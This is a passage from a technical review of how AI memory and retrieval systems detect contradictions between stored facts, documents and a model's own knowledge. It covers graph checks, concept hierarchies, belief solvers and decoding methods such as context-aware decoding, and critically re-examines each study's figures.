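The claim isn't quite right for Zep. According to *TOKI* (2026), which cites the systems' source code, Graphiti already uses a language model to choose between contradictory facts and then marks the older one as no longer valid. Zep's score of one in 50 may partly reflect the scoring, since a system that replaces an entry without reporting the conflict might get no credit for identifying it. But other evidence suggests that these systems handle updates badly. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a separate test of fact updating in which Zep scored 7 out of 100 and Mem0 18.

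Zhao and colleagues report no false alarm rate for this test. False alarms are a particular worry with guidelines because rules for different patients often look contradictory. In the recommendations on SGLT2 inhibitors, conflicts that depend on the patient's circumstances outnumbered outright contradictions by 66 to one. A check that caught every outright contradiction but also flagged a tenth of the circumstance-dependent conflicts would raise more than six false alarms for every outright contradiction it found.

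It is also unclear what MOSAIC compared the errors with, because the description mentions only the altered guidelines, not a correct copy stored beforehand. If 160/100 replaced 130/80, the store may have held nothing that contradicted it. MOSAIC could then have caught the error only if the guidelines gave the right target elsewhere, or if Qwen recognised the figure as wrong from its training. Part of the 66% may therefore measure a check against the model's parametric knowledge. Storing the correct guidelines first, and testing again with facts the model can't have learned, would show how well MOSAIC detects errors from the stored guidelines alone.

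MOSAIC detected 8 of the 11 implicit errors (72.7%), which require several steps of reasoning, and 25 of the 39 explicit ones (64.1%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the graph helps with multi-step reasoning, but 11 cases are too few to support this. One fewer detection would have lowered the implicit rate to 63.6%, just below the explicit rate. In MAGIC, which had many more cases, multi-step conflicts were harder for models to detect. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful because the check, as described, retrieves entries by similarity and doesn't follow the graph's links.

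Even the overall rate is uncertain because it comes from only 50 errors in one field of medicine. The usual 95% confidence interval for 33 out of 50 is about 52% to 78%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute about 60% of the 17 misses to logical contradictions between entries in distant parts of the graph, which the similarity search didn't bring together. They attribute the rest to wrong numbers that looked plausible. These shares don't match their results, in which eight of the missed errors were logical, five numerical and four semantic. Distance is still a believable cause, because two contradictory rules may share few words. A graph ought to help, since a search that started from a drug and followed links to every rule about it would find both rules even if they were worded differently.

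After detecting a conflict, a system must also update its stored information correctly. On HaluMem, a benchmark of long conversations, MOSAIC made 55.8% of the required updates correctly in the medium-length version and 83.3% in the long one, compared with 62.1% and 65.3% for MemOS, the best competing system. MOSAIC also made more false updates than any competing system in both versions (2.9% and 3.9%), which is worrying because it is meant to keep errors out of the store.

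### The same kind of check without a graph

The system in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* checks new text in much the same way but stores ordinary passages. It splits each uploaded PDF into passages of up to 1,000 characters and retrieves the 30 most similar stored passages for each one. It discards retrieved passages that come from the same file or fall below a similarity threshold. GPT-4o mini then compares the new passage with each remaining one. Its instructions are to find claims about the same entity, measure and time period before deciding whether they conflict. These instructions partly replace the relations and dates that a graph would use to match claims.

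If the model flags a conflict, the system holds back the new passage and shows a person both texts with the model's explanation. The person can keep the old passage, keep the new one, keep both tagged as conflicting, or write a replacement. In a test with 860 passages, the system flagged 173 cases for review, seven of which were false alarms.

The researchers then measured how the check affected answers to 200 questions about facts that had been changed in some of the uploaded documents. A passage with the false fact reached the model's context for 85% of the questions without the check and 18% with it. A simulated reviewer resolved every real conflict correctly, so human reviewers would probably do somewhat worse. Answers improved only slightly. The share containing the false fact fell from 3.5% to 0.5%, and accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. Many of the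 false facts were implausible, and the model often declined to answer instead of repeating them.

The system did worse on real contradictions from Wikipedia. When the judge saw both passages, it caught 67.4% of them. It caught 75.2% of the explicit contradictions and 53.6% of those that required reasoning, the opposite of the pattern Zhao and colleagues report for MOSAIC. About 16% of the pairs were worded too differently to pass the similarity threshold, so the complete system would have caught only 59.5%.

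Most of the misses among the PDF passages had the opposite cause. The two passages differed only in one name or number, and the judge treated the difference as unimportant. A guideline with one wrong blood pressure target would differ from the correct version in the same way.

The two systems' detection rates aren't comparable because one searched for errors in a guideline and the other compared pairs of passages. But without a graph, a simple similarity search and an older language model found most of the contradictions in PDFs, so MOSAIC's 66% is weak evidence that a graph is necessary.

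### What the graph adds

A graph could help with both kinds of miss. If extraction and matching work, looking up the same subject and relation finds a conflicting fact however it is worded. Comparing two values under a relation that allows only one also makes a changed number hard to dismiss. Splitting text into single claims may reduce false alarms too. When *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* increased the number of claims in each new passage from one to six, the judge found about as many real conflicts, but the share of its alarms that were right fell from 92.1% to 81.9%.

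A graph can also record what depends on a fact. *PACMI* (2026) describes an agent memory that links entries to the other entries they support and to the decisions that used them. When new evidence replaces an entry, the system follows these links and marks dependent conclusions for checking and dependent decisions as historical.

Suppose a clinic's agent stored the old blood pressure target of 140/90, concluded that a patient at 135/85 was within target, and left the dose unchanged. When the target becomes 130/80, that conclusion needs checking even though it doesn't mention 140/90. The separate target for patients awaiting surgery should stay the same, although its wording is very similar to the old target's. A similarity search could easily miss the conclusion and flag the surgery target.

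These benefits depend on the quality of the graph, and building one automatically introduces new errors. Wu and colleagues describe how a system that processes passages separately can extract both Joe Biden and Donald Trump as president of the United States, without dates, even if the original texts were consistent. In their comparison on medical questions, a graph-based system retrieved more of the necessary evidence than ordinary RAG (84.3% against 71.8%), but its results were less relevant (38.5% against 62.9%).

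To reduce this noise, MemGraphRAG uses only facts that follow a common pattern, such as "drug treats disease". This removes trivia like a patient's preference for tea, but it could also remove a rare exception to a medical rule before the conflict check.

Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, fell from 69.4% to 67.0% when they removed the step that resolves conflicts in the graph. That step also merges duplicate facts, so resolving contradictions may account for only part of the difference. When the researchers gave their cleaned graph to four other retrieval systems, average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

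Keeping old facts in a graph can also confuse the model that reads them. In *Ground Truth First*, the model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly with a memory that stored each version of a fact as a dated link, and 79 with one that described the history in prose. The researchers attribute the lower score to the links to superseded facts, which showed the model old values when it answered. A system can keep the old 140/90 target in its records, but it should probably leave that target out of the model's context unless someone asks about the past.

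None of these studies tests the same judge on the same documents with and without a graph, so they don't show how much the graph helps with detection. For now, the strongest argument for a graph is that it can trace the consequences of a change, which comparing similar passages can't do reliably.

### TruthfulRAG: a check against the model's memory

*TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) uses a graph to compare retrieved text with the model's parametric knowledge and decide what to put in the context for one question, whereas MOSAIC compares new text with a store and decides what to keep. TruthfulRAG leaves the store unchanged, so any contradictions between stored documents remain when the next question arrives.

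TruthfulRAG first has the model extract triples from the retrieved documents and joins them into a small graph. It then picks out the graph's entities and relations that best match the question, and collects paths of up to two links from those entities. Each path gets a score:

score = α × (share of the key entities on the path) + β × (share of the key relations on the path)

The weights α and β set the importance of each part. The system keeps the ten highest-scoring paths and adds descriptions of their entities and relations.

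The last step is an entropy filter. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 bits if the model is certain and 1 bit if it is split evenly between two tokens. TruthfulRAG calculates the average entropy *H* over an answer of *L* tokens:

*H* = −(1/*L*) Σₜ Σᵢ *p*ₜᵢ log₂ *p*ₜᵢ

Here *p*ₜᵢ is the probability of candidate token *i* at position *t*. The system calculates *H* once without any documents and once with each path, and takes the difference:

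Δ*H* = *H*(with the path) − *H*(without documents)

If Δ*H* exceeds a threshold, TruthfulRAG treats the path as a correction to the model's memory and includes it in the final prompt. The threshold is 1 for GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B, and 3 for Qwen2.5 7B.

However, a conflict doesn't always raise entropy. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to a target of 140/90, and a path from the 2017 guideline makes it assign 99% to 130/80 instead. The path has changed the answer, but Δ*H* is about zero, so the filter would discard the path.

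The thresholds are also puzzling. A model that splits its probability evenly between an old and a new token has an entropy of 1 bit, which doesn't exceed a threshold of 1. If the calculation uses ten candidate tokens, as the paper's general settings suggest, entropy can't go above 3.32 bits. To pass a threshold of 3, Qwen would have to assign equal probability to almost all ten tokens throughout its answer. Either very few paths pass, or the formula omits some detail of the actual program.

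The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four sets of questions. FaithfulRAG, the closest competing method, has the model write out its own knowledge and compare it with the documents.

| Model | No documents | Ordinary RAG | FaithfulRAG | TruthfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18.6 | 68.6 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.9 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.2 | 62.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |

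TruthfulRAG clearly beat ordinary RAG, but its overall lead over FaithfulRAG, which has no graph, was only 0.2 to 2.3 points. Most of GPT-4o mini's advantage came from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, where it scored 85.0% with TruthfulRAG and 78.8% with FaithfulRAG. Removing the graph from TruthfulRAG lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 0.5 to 4.7 points, depending on the questions, and removing the entropy filter lowered it by 0.2 to 2.9 points. With either part alone, TruthfulRAG kept most of its improvement over ordinary RAG.

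TruthfulRAG also did slightly better than ordinary RAG when the documents agreed with the correct answers (93.2% against 89.9% on one set, 98.3% against 97.9% on another), so the method doesn't seem to make answers worse when there is nothing to correct.

TruthfulRAG doesn't test whether the documents are true. A false path can raise a model's entropy as much as a true one, and the filter favours both. Most of the tests wouldn't reveal this, because they count the answer in the document as correct. One test set, FaithEval, includes deliberately counterfactual texts. Without documents, GPT-4o mini answered 68.7% of the ordinary SQuAD questions correctly but only 11.2% of those in the conflict version, which suggests that many of the expected answers there were altered. The results therefore show that TruthfulRAG makes models follow their documents more closely, which is an improvement only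 when the documents are reliable.

### When text, tables and graphs disagree

Some systems give a model both documents and triples, and the two may contradict each other. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on such conflicts in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*. For each of 802 simple questions, they gave the models a text and a set of triples, with one of the two sources supporting a wrong answer, and warned them that the evidence might be inconsistent.

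Wrong triples lowered scores more than wrong text did in all 12 models. GPT-5.1's F1 score, a measure of overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell by 43.4 points with wrong triples and 21.7 with wrong text. The researchers conclude that models rely more on short, explicit triples. But on 430 harder questions that required both sources, wrong text lowered scores more than wrong triples did in eight of the 12 models, so the conclusion doesn't hold for all questions. If it does hold for simple lookups, an error in a graph may be more harmful than the same error in a document.

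When asked to reason step by step, models relied more on text and often cited its detailed context as the reason. For example, GPT-4o initially gave both New York and Los Angeles as the city where Richard Nixon died. After reasoning, it chose Los Angeles, the wrong answer, because the text described it in more detail. Xie and colleagues similarly found that coherent passages with invented details easily sway models.

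Zhao, Zhu and colleagues tried to correct these preferences by having models list every possible answer with an explanation before choosing one. On the simple questions, this raised GPT-4o's score with wrong triples from 54.4 to 63.3 but lowered its score with wrong text from 70.4 to 63.7, so the average rose by only about one point. The method seems to have made GPT-4o rely on the two sources more equally without making it much better at identifying the correct one. It may be unreasonable to expect more, because the prompts gave no dates or sources that could show which was right. The scoring also penalises a model for reporting both answers, although that may be the most honest response.

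In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026) looked for real, rather than artificial, conflicts between Wikipedia and Wikidata. A language model translated 2,870 questions, with answers in Wikipedia's tables and related text, into database queries for Wikidata. Their system, Kontrast, then compared the Wikidata results with the Wikipedia answers. When the largest of three models wrote the queries, 61.4% of the comparable answers didn't match.

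| Result of the comparison | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 38.6% | "George II" and "George II of Great Britain" |
| Wikidata more precise or complete | 11.3% | A film's year of release in the table, exact dates by country in Wikidata |
| Table more precise or complete | 9.4% | Seven actors in the table, one in Wikidata |
| Different dates | 2.0% | The finale of a series before and after its renewal |
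| Different answer | 38.7% | Dakar's elevation given as 22 m and as 10 m |

The 61.4% mismatch rate includes answers that do not contradict each other. In 22.7% of cases, the answers differed only in detail or date. The "different answer" group mixes real conflicts with questions that were badly translated into queries, and even the two elevations for Dakar may come from different places in the city. With the same Wikipedia and Wikidata data, the smallest model's queries produced mismatches in 68.4% of cases, so poor translation seems responsible for some of the mismatches, and perhaps many. A reviewer agreed with all 50 labels a language model gave to a sample of results, but checked only how the two answers related, not whether the query was correct.

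A check against a domain graph should test for differences in precision and date before it reports a conflict. Otherwise, it would treat "1981" and "30 March 1981" as conflicting release dates for the same film.

Many queries also returned nothing, sometimes because Wikidata lacked the fact. For example, it has an entry for the novel *Writers & Lovers*, but the entry lists no publisher. A document that named the wrong publisher would pass a check against that graph because it would contradict no stored fact.

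## Trees and concept hierarchies as a check on consistency

A hierarchy can fill some of the gaps in a graph because lower items inherit the properties of higher ones. If a store has a rule for all surgeons and lists cardiac surgeons as a kind of surgeon, a document that denies the rule for cardiac surgeons contradicts the store, even though nobody entered the rule for cardiac surgeons specifically.

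### Exclusion between branches

A hierarchy can also record that two branches exclude each other. Two classes are disjoint if nothing could belong to both, as with mammals and fish. Subclasses inherit the exclusion, so no dolphin can be a shark. If the store lists Flipper as a mammal and a new text describes Flipper as a fish, a program can report a contradiction. Without the exclusion, it would record Flipper as both.

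Few hierarchies include such exclusions, perhaps because they seem too obvious to write down. *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* (Crum, De Santis and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found them in only 97 of 1,275 ontologies (formal descriptions of a domain's classes and relations). The researchers used small language models to fill in the missing exclusions for DBpedia, a public knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. Their program queried the model about a pair of classes only if the answer didn't already follow from the hierarchy.

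Accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. Llama 3 8B was right 37% of the time when asked whether one class was disjoint from another, and 80% when asked whether a member of one could be a member of the other. The version the researchers chose, Gemma 2 9B with a short task description, found 97% of the known disjoint pairs. Its overall accuracy was only 79%, which implies that it also labeled as disjoint about 30% of the pairs that overlap in DBpedia. Some of those overlaps may be errors in DBpedia, but others are real. For example, the model labeled mosques and museums as disjoint, although Hagia Sophia in Istanbul has been both. A consistency check that used this label would reject true statements, and every subclass would inherit the mistake.

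### An exception or an error

Suppose a hospital network keeps this small tree:

- **Medical specialist:** must be board certified
  - **Surgeon:** works at most four days a week
    - **Paediatric surgeon**
    - **Cardiac surgeon**
  - **Dermatologist**

A new document states that paediatric surgeons don't need board certification. The tree has no entry about certification for paediatric surgeons, so a simple lookup would find no conflict. A program that climbs the tree also finds nothing at "surgeon", but one level higher it finds the rule for medical specialists.

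The contradiction depends on four statements: the new one, the rule, and the two links that classify paediatric surgeons as surgeons and surgeons as medical specialists. At least one of them must be wrong or incomplete. The path through the tree therefore gives a reviewer a short list of statements to check, including old assumptions that don't appear in the new document.

The tree can't show which of the four is at fault. If the document has a misprint, the system should reject the new statement. But the document may have left out a condition, such as the network letting newly qualified paediatric surgeons work under supervision for two years before they are certified. The system should then attach an exception to new paediatric surgeons only and keep the general rule for everyone else, including cardiac surgeons. An exception usually comes from someone with the authority to change the rule,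 and it has limits that a reviewer can check. The store should also mark which rules are policies and which are definitions, because only policies allow exceptions. A hospital can waive a certification requirement, but a surgeon is a doctor by definition.

In default reasoning, the study of rules that hold unless something overrides them, the more specific statement often takes precedence. For example, birds fly, but penguins are birds that don't. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes this "penguin principle" among the 21 patterns it tests. The principle works well for accepted facts, but it would be useless for checking new statements, because any false statement about a subclass would pass as an exception. Treating every rule as strict would block true exceptions. *Mental Model Management* (2026), a design for agent memory, avoids both errors by keeping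 both statements and recording the conflict as a problem to solve.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests how well models handle exceptions. Its hierarchies use invented words such as "Kitylu" so that models can't answer from stored knowledge. Each conversation begins with background rules and then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model answers the same question with yes, no or unknown. Some facts block a property for one class, while others concern a neighbouring branch and shouldn't change the answer.

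The hierarchies were either single chains or branching trees. On the easy versions, GPT-5.1 answered 93.0% of questions correctly for one kind and 96.6% for the other. On the larger, deeper hard versions, it scored 70.5% and 80.3%, while Llama 3.1 70B dropped to 53.9% and 36.4%. The lower Llama score is just above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three answers.

In a separate test with default rules, nearly all of the nine models did better with facts that supported their current answer than with facts that defeated it. Several identified a fact as weakening the conclusion but kept it anyway. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But a supporting fact requires no change of answer, so a model that just repeated its last answer would show the same gap.

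### Using a hierarchy to test a model

Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM (2024) used concept hierarchies to find contradictions in models' own knowledge. In *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, they took a small hierarchy of medical specialists from Wikidata and generated 119 clusters of yes-or-no questions. The answers within each cluster should agree. For example, a model that accepts that a surgeon is a type of medical specialist should also accept that every surgeon is one. Some clusters ask about unrelated classes, such as surgeons and hypnotherapists, and others follow a chain of several links. Eleven clusters test inheritance. If a surgeon's field is surgery and an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon is a surgeon, that person's field should be surgery too.

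The researchers then added the facts that models had missed to the prompt and repeated the questions. In the table, a cluster counts as failed if the answers were mixed or all wrong, except for inheritance, where only clusters with mixed answers count.

| Model | All clusters failed: plain prompt | With facts | Inheritance clusters failed (of 11): plain prompt | With facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
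| Mistral 7B | 9.2% | 5.0% | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.0% | 6.7% | 4 | 1 |
| Falcon 180B | 19.3% | 11.8% | 4 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25.2% | 10.1% | 4 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26.9% | 10.9% | 5 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.9% | 10.1% | 4 | 3 |
| Flan-UL2 | 32.8% | 13.4% | 6 | 3 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 34.5% | 9.2% | 4 | 0 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 41.2% | 14.3% | 4 | 3 |

The smallest Mistral model did best, so size alone didn't make the models consistent. The added facts nearly gave the answers, so the remaining failures are more striking than the improvement. Inheritance looks like the weakest point, but eleven clusters is a very small sample, and some of the answers marked wrong are defensible. For example, it is more exact to say that an orthopaedic paediatric surgeon's field is orthopaedic paediatric surgery.

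These models are now old. *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Uceda-Sosa, Chang et al., 2025) extended the method to eight domains, from software to natural disasters, and tested 11 models from the DeepSeek, Llama, Granite and Mistral families. All except Mixtral 8x7B Instruct are newer. The models gave mixed answers in about 10% of clusters, with little difference between sizes or versions. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers kept only rewordings that the models treated as equivalent. In about another 2% of clusters, the models consistently disagreed with Wikidata, usually by denying a link that it contains.

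A model that checks new statements against a tree may therefore judge the same statement differently depending on the wording of the question. Ordinary software can follow the links and apply inheritance without this problem, so the model is needed only to turn sentences into entries.

Two other papers test for the same kind of inconsistency. *TAXI* (2024) edits a model to treat, for example, a pit bull as a type of cat. The model should then change only the pit bull's properties that differ between cats and dogs. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model write something that fits a concept, then asks the same model whether it fits.

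These studies all test models, and little research uses a domain tree to screen new text for contradictions. The 2025 IBM study comes closest, because it also uses the models' disagreements to find doubtful parts of Wikidata. In music genres, the 100 most disputed links accounted for 48.8% of all disagreements, and many involved English folk and country music, where contributors use the terms differently. But the researchers didn't measure how many of the disputed links were wrong. A direct test would add false statements and genuine exceptions at several depths of a domain tree, then compare the tree's detection and false alarm rates with those of an ordinary similarity search.

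Better-tested systems use trees or graphs to store reasoning steps or a record of changes, so their results don't show how well a tree of domain content would detect conflicts.

### Checking a model's beliefs against each other

BeliefBank, a system from 2021, used a logic solver to find contradictions among a model's answers, but people had to write the rules connecting those answers. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues had the model supply the rules in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023). Their system, REFLEX, uses entailment trees, which have a conclusion at the top and statements below that together imply it. For example, "giraffes give live birth" follows from "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".

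For each possible answer to a question, REFLEX has the model write supporting statements, then support for those statements, and so on. It prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and whether each inference holds. It also adds the opposite of each statement, since only one of the two can be true. The resulting belief graph has more than 350 statements per question on average. A solver then looks for the way to remove the contradictions with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for flipping a statement between true and false is the model's confidence in its original judgment, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the model's confidence in that rule.

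Suppose a model is 95% confident that medical specialists need certification and 99% confident in each link and inference, but only 60% confident that paediatric surgeons are exempt. The solver resolves the contradiction by dropping the exemption, because it is the belief held with the least confidence. It would do the same if the exemption were a true exception, because the method measures how well beliefs fit together without using outside evidence.

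REFLEX raised consistency on three sets of questions from 85.7–88.2% to about 96%. Consistency is the share of applicable rules whose conclusion the system also accepts. The solver optimizes for this directly, so a large gain was likely. Accuracy hardly changed (79.4% to 79.9%, 74.0% to 75.0%, and 80.2% to 80.0%). In a review of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved a false belief that the system failed to correct. In one case, the model gave high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver changed a correct belief about deltas to match.

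### Tree of Editing

REFLEX uses only what the model already believes, while Tree of Editing also uses a store of new facts. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents the method, which addresses a weakness of answering a question in a single chain of steps, where one wrong step spoils all the later ones. In the paper's example, a system looks up the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and retrieves an irrelevant fact about the author of *The Little Prince*. It wrongly treats this fact as a correction, so its next question is which country Saint-Exupéry came from.

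The method works as follows:

1. **Branch.** The model breaks the question into up to three simpler ones and answers each from memory.
2. **Fetch.** A search retrieves the most similar entry from the store of new facts.
3. **Compare.** A separate small model, the observer, classifies the entry as supporting the answer, contradicting it or having no bearing on it. If "no bearing" is the most likely label, the model's answer stands. Otherwise, the retrieved entry replaces it.
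4. **Score.** The system rates each result for relevance and usefulness, and keeps the best two at each level.
5. **Finish.** The system repeats these steps until at least two paths contain enough evidence, then chooses the answer from the path with the highest average score.

The observer checks whether an entry conflicts with the model's answer, but not which of them is true. When they conflict, the system always uses the entry, so it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly dated the first transplant of a pig's heart into a person to 7 January 2022. The system replaced this with an entry that gave 10 January, the day the hospital announced the operation.

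MQuAKE-CF tests models on questions that take two to four steps to answer and depend on facts that have been changed. With Llama 3 8B, Tree of Editing answered 53.1% correctly, compared with 48.3% for the best competing method. With Qwen2.5 14B, it led by 38.9% to 36.6%. On longer versions of the questions, its scores with these two models fell to 27.9% and 13.9%, but it still did better than the other methods. With GPT-4o mini, a competing method was slightly better (55.3% against 54.1%).

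DUNE states its new facts in ordinary sentences. On DUNE's questions about new information, Tree of Editing scored 93.3% with Llama and 94.0% with Qwen, at most two points above the best competitor. The method also lowered Llama's accuracy from 65.2% to 61.4% on questions that the new facts shouldn't affect.

Guo and colleagues also varied the width of the tree. The first row of the table is for a single chain, which is the closest condition to having no tree.

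| Paths kept per level | New questions per step | MQuAKE-CF | DUNE: new information | DUNE: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42.0% | 74.2% | 68.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 45.9% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 53.1% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 5 | 52.7% | 94.0% | 84.4% |

Branching helped, but perhaps not for the reason the researchers give. DUNE's questions take one step, so errors have little chance to build up, yet the score on new information still rose by 19 points. Branching also produces more questions, which means more searches and more chances to find the right entry. Running the single chain several times and taking the most common answer would be a fairer comparison.

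Replacing the small observer with Llama 3 8B, the same model that wrote the answers, reduced accuracy on MQuAKE-CF from 53.1% to 38.1%, while using GPT-4o mini gave 51.8%. The researchers chose a separate observer because models tend to favour their own memory, but Llama may simply be a poor judge. It classified 78.5% of cases correctly, compared with 92.0% for the small observer and 91.5% for GPT-4o mini. Having Llama judge another model's answers would help separate the two explanations. The small observer's clearest advantage over GPT-4o mini is speed, since it takes 0.09 seconds per decision instead of 1.58.

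### Finding the step that introduced an error

A wrong entry may not cause a conflict until much later, after the system has built other entries on it. *Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in maps that a language model draws from written directions. The system keeps a history tree, which records when each link entered the map and which observation it came from.

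In one example, the model records the wrong direction from room E to room G. The error goes unnoticed until two routes from room B, one through C and the other through E, G and H, place rooms D and I in the same spot. The system traces both routes back through the history to the last step they share, at B. The error probably lies on one of the six links after that point. The system ranks these links by how many later rooms depend on them, how many conflicts they are in, and how many of the conflicting routes use them, then inspects the highest-ranked first.

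Across 1,160 generated maps, this search ruled out an average of 47.8% of the links, and the true error was among the remaining links in 81.1% of cases. The search always kept errors of direction or position, but when two places had the same name, it kept the true error in only 42.4% of cases.

Repairing the error was harder. The researchers gave three models maps from 42 text games, with 534 conflicts in total. Without help, GPT-5.5 left 609 conflicts, more than it started with. The ranking reduced this to 396, but adding access to the history raised it to 458. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with the history, leaving 625 conflicts with both aids and 827 with the ranking alone, but its maps still had more conflicts than at the start. A simple program that deleted every link involved in a conflict left only 98. It also lost fewer correct links than GPT-5.5 did with the ranking (56 against 86).

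The same kind of record could help with a domain tree. If paediatric surgeons appear to be exempt from certification, a reviewer could look up which documents added the rule and each link, and what else has changed since. But the search has to start from a visible contradiction, so a wrong entry that contradicts nothing would stay in the tree.

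## Methods that make a model favour one source

Even if a store contains no false entries, a model's outdated memory can override a correct one. A false search result can also make a model drop a correct answer from memory. Several methods therefore change how much a model relies on each source when it answers. Developers can adjust the model's next-word predictions, switch off part of the network, have the model write out its stored knowledge first, or train it further.

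### Context-aware decoding

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding (CAD) for models that ignore the documents they are given. In its opening example, LLaMA is told that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers that Argentina has won twice.

Before writing each token, a model gives every candidate a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. A lead of one point makes a candidate about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. CAD runs the model once with the context and once without it, then combines the scores:

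new score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context

If α is 0, nothing changes. A larger α subtracts more of what the model would have written from memory.

Suppose a document supports a new answer that contradicts the stored one. The new answer scores 2.0 with the document and 0 without it, while the old answer scores 1.5 and 3.0. In ordinary decoding, the new answer leads by 0.5 points, which gives it a probability of about 62% if only these two answers are counted. With α = 1, the new answer gets 2 × 2.0 − 0 = 4.0 and the old one gets 2 × 1.5 − 3.0 = 0. The lead grows to four points and the probability to about 98%, whether or not the document is true.

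The main test of context-aware decoding (CAD) was NQ-Swap, a question set built by entity substitution, in which the name substituted into the passage counts as correct. LLaMA-30B gave that name for 9.6% of questions with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 11B improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. CAD therefore seems to help most with models that make little use of their context, as many did in 2023.

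CAD can also spoil an answer on which both sources agree. Suppose a passage confirms that Paris is the capital of France but also mentions Lyon. Paris scores 3.0 with or without the passage, while Lyon scores 1.0 with it and −2.0 without it. Ordinary decoding gives Paris 88% of the probability. With α = 1, Paris stays at 3.0 but Lyon rises to 4.0, which leaves Paris with 27%. CAD favours the word whose score the passage raised most, even if the passage supports another word better.

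### Setting the strength automatically

*AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by computing a new α for every token, equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the context. This divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no candidate in common. If the two candidates in each example above are the only ones, α is about 0.30 for the contradicting document and 0.05 for the passage about Paris.

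CK-PLUG, the method in *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), can push in either direction. It first compares the entropy of the two predictions. If the context makes the model less certain, CK-PLUG treats the token as a possible conflict and mixes two scores:

mixed score = *w* × (log-probability without context) + (1 − *w*) × (change in log-probability due to context)

At *w* = 1, only memory counts, and at *w* = 0, only the change due to the context does. At *w* = 0.5, the two memory terms cancel, so the candidates keep their ordinary order. A person can set *w*, or CK-PLUG can calculate it as the entropy with context divided by the sum of the entropies with and without context.

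The table applies each method to the two examples.

| Example | Ordinary decoding | CAD (α = 1) | AdaCAD | CK-PLUG (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document contradicts memory: probability of the new answer | 62% | 98% | 83% | 18% |
| Passage agrees with memory: probability of Paris | 88% | 27% | 87% | 99% |

AdaCAD and automatic CK-PLUG use the same two predictions but choose opposite answers in the first example because of their formulas. AdaCAD's α is never negative, so it can only push towards the context. CK-PLUG acts only when the context has raised the entropy, and then the calculated *w* is always above 0.5, which pushes towards memory. TruthfulRAG, by contrast, uses the text when entropy rises enough. Researchers do not agree on what a model's uncertainty implies about which source is right.

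#### How much the automatic methods gain

Wang, Prasad and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on NQ-Swap and on passages they had edited to agree with the model's own answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Contradicting passages | Agreeing passages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 | 69.9 |
| CAD | 79.6 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 | 74.6 |

AdaCAD has the best average because half of the passages conflict. With the same scores on each type of passage, ordinary decoding would have the best average if fewer than about 14% of passages conflicted, and CAD would if more than about 57% did.

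Across six sets of questions and four models, AdaCAD beat CAD by an average of 14.2 percentage points but ordinary decoding by only 2.4. With both Llama 3 models, the whole gain over ordinary decoding came from NQ-Swap, and on the other five sets AdaCAD averaged 0.2 to 0.3 points lower. Much of AdaCAD's lead over CAD arose because CAD used α = 1, a value suited to NQ-Swap, on every set. When the researchers tuned α separately for each of the other five sets, CAD's average with Llama 3 8B rose from 43.3% to 59.2%, compared with 62.6% for AdaCAD.

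The researchers first tested CK-PLUG's manual control on questions with altered passages. Llama 3 8B's memorisation ratio was 43.5% with ordinary decoding, and changing *w* produced ratios from 9.9% to 71.9%. This shows that the control works, but not which value of *w* to use. They also compared CK-PLUG's automatic mode with ordinary RAG on six tasks that used Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 46.7% on HotpotQA and from 45.2% to 46.5% on Natural Questions, but fell from 86.4% to 86.1% on a fact-checking task.

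*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes a similar way to control, inside the network, which source a model uses. The researchers trained models to answer from either the context or memory on request, and found one direction in the activations of a single layer that encodes the choice. This direction also controlled the choice in versions of the models without that training.

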